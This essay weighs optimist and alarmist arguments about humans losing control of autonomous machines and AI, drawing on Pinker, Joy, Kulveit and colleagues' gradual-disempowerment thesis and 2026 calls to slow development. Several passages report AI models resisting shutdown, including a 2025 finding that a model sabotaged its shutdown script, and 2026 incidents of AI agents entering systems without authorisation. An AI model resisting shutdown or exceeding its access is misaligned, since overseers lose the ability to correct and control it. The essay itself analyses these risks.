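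404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* argues that Andreessen is attacking a strawman, since most reasonable people like technology in general. That seems right, because his list of enemies includes "risk management", and an inspector can ask for a second sensor on an aircraft without being against aircraft.

Andreessen concedes to the alarmists that machines remove choices from people's lives, but he thinks material abundance gives people more freedom than they lose. His argument depends on people continuing to receive that abundance, which some alarmists doubt.

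### Machines with no wish to rule

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker offers a calmer optimism in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay for a 2019 collection about Norbert Wiener. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argues that the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. Humans want to dominate their rivals because natural selection is a competition. Engineers have no need to build that drive into a machine, so even a very intelligent machine may not want to rule anyone. Arthur Samuel had given Wiener a similar answer in 1960.

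Pinker adds that a hostile machine would need human help to get processors, power and robotic limbs, and would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" without that help. He also dismisses the fear that a machine will cause disaster by following a goal too literally. He says this would require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it.

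Pinker's description of AI as confined to narrow problems with well-defined inputs and outputs was fair at the time but no longer is.

His point about motives is sound but limited, because a machine can work against its operators without wanting power. Stuart Russell points out that a robot can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off, so the goal of fetching coffee gives it a reason to prevent that. There is some laboratory evidence of this in software. Palisade Research, an American non-profit, reported in 2025 that an OpenAI model sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Physical machines that pursue no goal have also worked against their operators. On the Lion Air flight, a single faulty vane caused Boeing's software to counteract the captain's commands.

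The claim about human help is weaker still, because people regularly give machines control of the engineered world, one useful piece at a time and sometimes after poor testing.

Pinker's best argument is that laws and norms explain almost all the differences in political freedom between countries, and technology almost none. Rich democracies could have put a government camera in every bar and bedroom, but they haven't. China, which has both advanced technology and extensive surveillance, shows that technology does not protect freedom where those laws and norms are missing. Pinker could accept that, but it makes his optimism depend on laws and norms that he cannot promise will last.

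### Whether machines spread slowly enough

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that institutions will have time to adapt. The two Princeton computer scientists reject both camps' habit of treating AI as a kind of separate species. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" despite the enormous changes both brought.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their argument on the gap between inventing a technology and using it. Once a laboratory has a capable system, companies still have to turn it into products, and customers have to reorganise their work around them. Regulation, liability and the need for proof slow this further where mistakes can kill. They therefore expect the effects on society to take decades, which would give people time to notice and correct problems. Their companion essay of September 2025, *A guide to understanding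 AI as normal technology*, explains why they find so little middle ground with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. The two sides disagree about what causes social change.

Driverless cars fit this account well. In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo, and 17 years later Waymo had about 3,000 cars in six cities. Even if its mileage doubled every year from now on, it would need about 14 years to match all American driving. Airliners fit too, because European regulators have paused work on flying with fewer pilots.

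Military drones fit this claim badly, because an army at war accepts failures that no aviation regulator would allow. Ukraine used hardly any first-person-view drones when Russia invaded in 2022, but three years later it planned to buy millions.

Counting machines to measure the spread of autonomous systems also misses changes to their software. Waymo needed years to put 3,000 cars on the road, but it can change how all of them drive with one software update. A regulator may therefore have only days to examine the car's latest behaviour, even after a decade of getting used to the car.

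The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI similar to earlier technologies, because a gradual start reveals little about what comes later. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a more damaging objection. It interprets an interview with Narayanan as describing a fairly near future in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI. If that counts as normal, a normal technology can still leave people with little real control. Like a hurried target reviewer, an executive who always accepts the machine's advice is only nominally in the loop.

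### Machines that nobody can switch off

Bill Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems when he published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), the best-known alarmist essay of its time. The essay quotes at length a passage that troubled him in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Readers of the book learned only on turning the page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but "saw some merit" in the reasoning.

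In the passage, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, without ever deciding to hand over power or having machines seize it. Meanwhile, society becomes so complicated that people can no longer make the decisions that keep it running. By then they can't switch the machines off, because doing so "would amount to suicide".

Joy himself mostly feared things that copy themselves, such as engineered organisms, microscopic machines and eventually robots. But he also warned of drift, in which a series of "small, individually sensible advances" could add up to great danger. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

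Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, replied that Joy had looked at the technology and ignored the society around it. They thought that courts, markets, governments and protest movements could restrain technology in ways Joy had missed. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted household uranium supplies and nuclear cars. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but costs, protests, politics and engineering trouble kept the number to about 100. Brown and Duguid's more recent example was genetically modified crops, which had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s until consumers and regulators forced companies to retreat.

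Genetically modified crops also show how hard such forecasts are. Brown and Duguid quoted a supporter who declared food biotechnology "dead", but farmers now plant these crops on roughly 200 million hectares.

Their examples are mostly of things people declined to adopt, while the passage Joy quoted is about things people have adopted and can't give up. When Waymo took its taxis off freeways in May 2026, passengers could take another route or drive themselves. In a city whose residents had sold their cars and never learned to drive, the same decision would leave nurses unable to get to work. The company could still stop the fleet, but its safety committee would think much harder before doing so because stopping it would cause far more harm.

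People can depend on a system and still control it. Cities depend on electricity so completely that a month-long outage would kill many people, yet people still run the grid. After the 2015 cyberattack on its grid, Ukraine still had manual controls and staff who could use them. The alarmist case is strongest where both the manual controls and the staff who can use them disappear.

### When the whole fleet fails at once

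Dependence on autonomous machines does the most damage when many of them stop at once. Suppose a country relies on 100,000 driverless vehicles, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, a few tow trucks can handle them, because about one vehicle fails per day on average. Five or more fail on the same day about once every nine months, and ten or more about once in 25,000 years.

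Now suppose all the vehicles run the same software, with a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of a fault that stops every one of them. The average is still one failed vehicle per day, but all 100,000 fail together, about once every 100,000 days, or 274 years.

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Likely record after ten years | About 3,650 failures | No failures (96% likely) |
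| Worst day in a century | Perhaps seven or eight vehicles | Usually none, but possibly all 100,000 |

Average safety figures can therefore make the more dangerous fleet look better. After ten years, anyone comparing the two records would almost certainly choose the fleet with the shared fault. Showing with 95% confidence that such a failure has a daily chance of no more than 1 in 100,000 would take about 820 years without one. The studies of Waymo's crashes measure ordinary accidents well, but they can't rule out this sort of failure.

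The 274 years also apply to only one fleet. A country that depended on 50 such fleets, each with its own shared fault of the same probability, would lose one about every five and a half years.

Something similar has already happened in software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand.

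Remote assistants would be of little use in such a failure, since a staff the size of Waymo's would need about six hours to give each vehicle 15 seconds. A driver in every vehicle would be much better, provided that the manual controls still worked and the driver was still able to drive. Human errors are also less likely to coincide, since one drunk driver doesn't impair drivers in other cities, although people with the same training can share a mistake, as the Patriot crews did. But paying 100,000 drivers to wait 274 years would be very expensive, and after a few uneventful years most of them would not be watching the road.

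People can do more, at much lower cost, before a fault spreads. Suppose the operating company installs each update on 1,000 vehicles, 1% of its fleet, and has someone review the results for a week before it updates the rest. Any fault that appears that week stops only those vehicles. The review does not catch a fault that only a rare event triggers, such as a citywide power failure.

The country could also insist on two suppliers with different software. With half the vehicles on each, it would lose half of them about every 137 years instead of all of them every 274, and would almost never lose both halves on the same day. This assumes the two suppliers make different mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers independently write 27 versions of the same program, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by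 chance.

### How competition removes operators

In Joy's essay people drift into dependence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain what might push them. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human work.
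3. If machines do the work, people lose much of that influence.
4. Markets and governments already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. A loss of influence in one area weakens people in the others. Companies that profit from automation, for example, can spend the money on lobbying.
6. Together these losses could leave humanity permanently unable to direct its own future or even meet its basic needs.

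No machine has to seek power for any of this to happen, so Pinker's argument about motives doesn't touch it.

The third step concerns operators. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose to companies that don't. For example, if a backup driver in a self-driving taxi costs $30 an hour, supervision adds $15 to the cost of a half-hour trip. Two minutes of a remote assistant's time at the same wage adds $1. A company that keeps the driver has to charge $14 more or lose money on every trip, and few passengers will pay that much extra for a driver who almost never has to intervene.

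Expectations can speed this up. If young people think airlines will soon fly without copilots, fewer will pay for the training. Airlines will then be short of pilots, which gives them another reason to stop using copilots.

Governments face similar pressure from rival governments to replace human staff. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who can refuse an order or let the government fall. Automated forces would remove that check. People who want weapons to work without operators usually discuss accuracy and casualties, and rarely consider the loss of this check.

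Kulveit and colleagues also think that human supervision could become a formality, because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. Politicians would still pass the laws, but AI systems would draft them and carry them out, and officials might need more AI to check the results. This can happen to a single task, as it did when reviewers had seconds to approve each military target. That doesn't show it would happen to a whole government, and people can supervise fast machines without following every action if they set limits beforehand. It is less clear whether they would still understand the limits they were setting.

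The evidence for the larger argument is thin. By the paper's own figures, labour's share of American GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century, through electrification and the arrival of computers. The paper's historical parallel is the oil-rich state, which can ignore its citizens because it needs little tax from them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, which supports Pinker's view that institutions matter more.

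Competition does not always lead companies to remove human operators either. Airlines could save a lot of money by flying with one pilot, but none of the large ones does because the rules require two. A company that keeps its operators loses customers only if its rivals are free to remove theirs. This is a good reason for optimism about industries with a strong regulator, but not about armies, which have none.

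In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects more broadly that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that makes it worse but omit the feedback that would slow it, such as protest, political conflict and organised resistance. He thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could alone cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before any such AI exists, much as a rumour can bring down a sound bank.

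The charge is a little unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss attempts to resist. They warn, for example, that people who lose their jobs will depend on the state if it protects them. But they never show that resistance would usually fail, and Jedlička is right that people have often resisted successfully in the past. His own view is not especially reassuring, because an upheaval could lead to sensible laws or make frightened governments automate their armies faster.

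### Whether people ever had control

Edward Lee, a Berkeley engineer who has spent much of his career on cyber-physical systems, thinks the whole argument rests on a mistake. In *Are We Losing Control?*, he says people can't lose control because they never had it.

Lee used to think of the software he wrote as his own creation, a belief he now calls "digital creationism". In his view, an engineer's tools, libraries and programming languages shape a program more than the engineer's decisions do, and its users then decide whether it survives. He borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that Breton fishermen copied the boats that came back. The builders only supplied the variations, and the sea determined which designs were copied.

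He argues that laws aimed at companies will therefore disappoint. Privacy laws have produced many pop-ups but little privacy, because people want the services and click "accept". A society can at most nudge technology with incentives, penalties and education. He also doubts that requiring a human in the loop of a weapon would help much, because machines are so good at influencing people's decisions. He doesn't think this is a reason to give up, because steady nudging can eventually change the direction technology takes.

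Brown and Duguid also start from the idea that technology and society shape each other, but they reach a more hopeful conclusion. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* reports that most academics who study the subject are also more hopeful and generally think society shapes technology, while public figures talk about AI as if it were out of control.

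Lee's best examples are websites and phone games, which anyone can release without permission. But an airline can't fly a new aircraft until a regulator has certified it, and regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, which is much stronger control than nudging. His argument works better for the general direction of technology, since no regulator decided that the world should have air travel and none could easily abolish it now.

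### Physical systems, software and forecasts

The same difference between aircraft and websites matters throughout the dispute. Someone has to manufacture, fuel, insure and usually license a physical machine, and each of those steps gives people a chance to stop it. Software can spread around the world in minutes at almost no cost. Some people fear that it will go where nobody meant it to, and this happened in 2026, when AI agents reached real computer systems without authorisation. Those incidents don't show that driverless cars or missile batteries will do anything similar, but an agent that can get into a computer network could be dangerous if the network controls a power station.

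| Premise | Evidence so far | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Delay costs lives | Waymo's lower crash rate | Equally large gains in other fields |
| Machines have no drive to dominate | None seen in the physical systems described here; some language models have resisted shutdown in tests | How much more capable systems will behave |
| Machines spread slowly | True of driverless cars and airliners, false of drones | Decades of time to adapt |
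| Competition removes operators | Uber's cut from two operators to one; but airliners still have two pilots | The same outcome across the whole economy |
| People can't switch the machines off | Heavy dependence on power grids, which people can still run | Dependence on AI with no manual substitute |
| Supervision becomes nominal | Hurried review of military targets | Governments that supervise in name only |

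Almost all the evidence in the middle column comes from single machines or single industries. Both camps extend it to civilisation by assuming that the rest of society will behave like their preferred example, often driverless cars for optimists and autonomous weapons for alarmists.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, some of the people building the most advanced AI were asking for its development to slow down. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI was starting to improve itself "across the industry". ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) lists his three proposals: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the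 first regardless of what its rivals did. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

The second proposal addresses competitive pressure, which Anthropic knew from experience. In February it had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Alarmists can cite this as a very clear example of their argument. Optimists can reply that the September essay supports their own view, since people noticed a danger and began to respond.

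Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that a general slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His argument holds if every company is equally careful when a delay is expensive.

President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (Axios, 2026) describes his alternative, which amounts to having one person supervise all AI.

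On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. These measures could help a company find its own mistakes, but they do nothing about competition, because no company has to wait for another and nobody can enforce the accord in court. In early October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo (2026).

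The United States had also announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). It could help if a dangerous system took days to spread. It would be far too slow to stop a flash war already under way, but it could help prevent one if the two governments used it beforehand to agree on limits.
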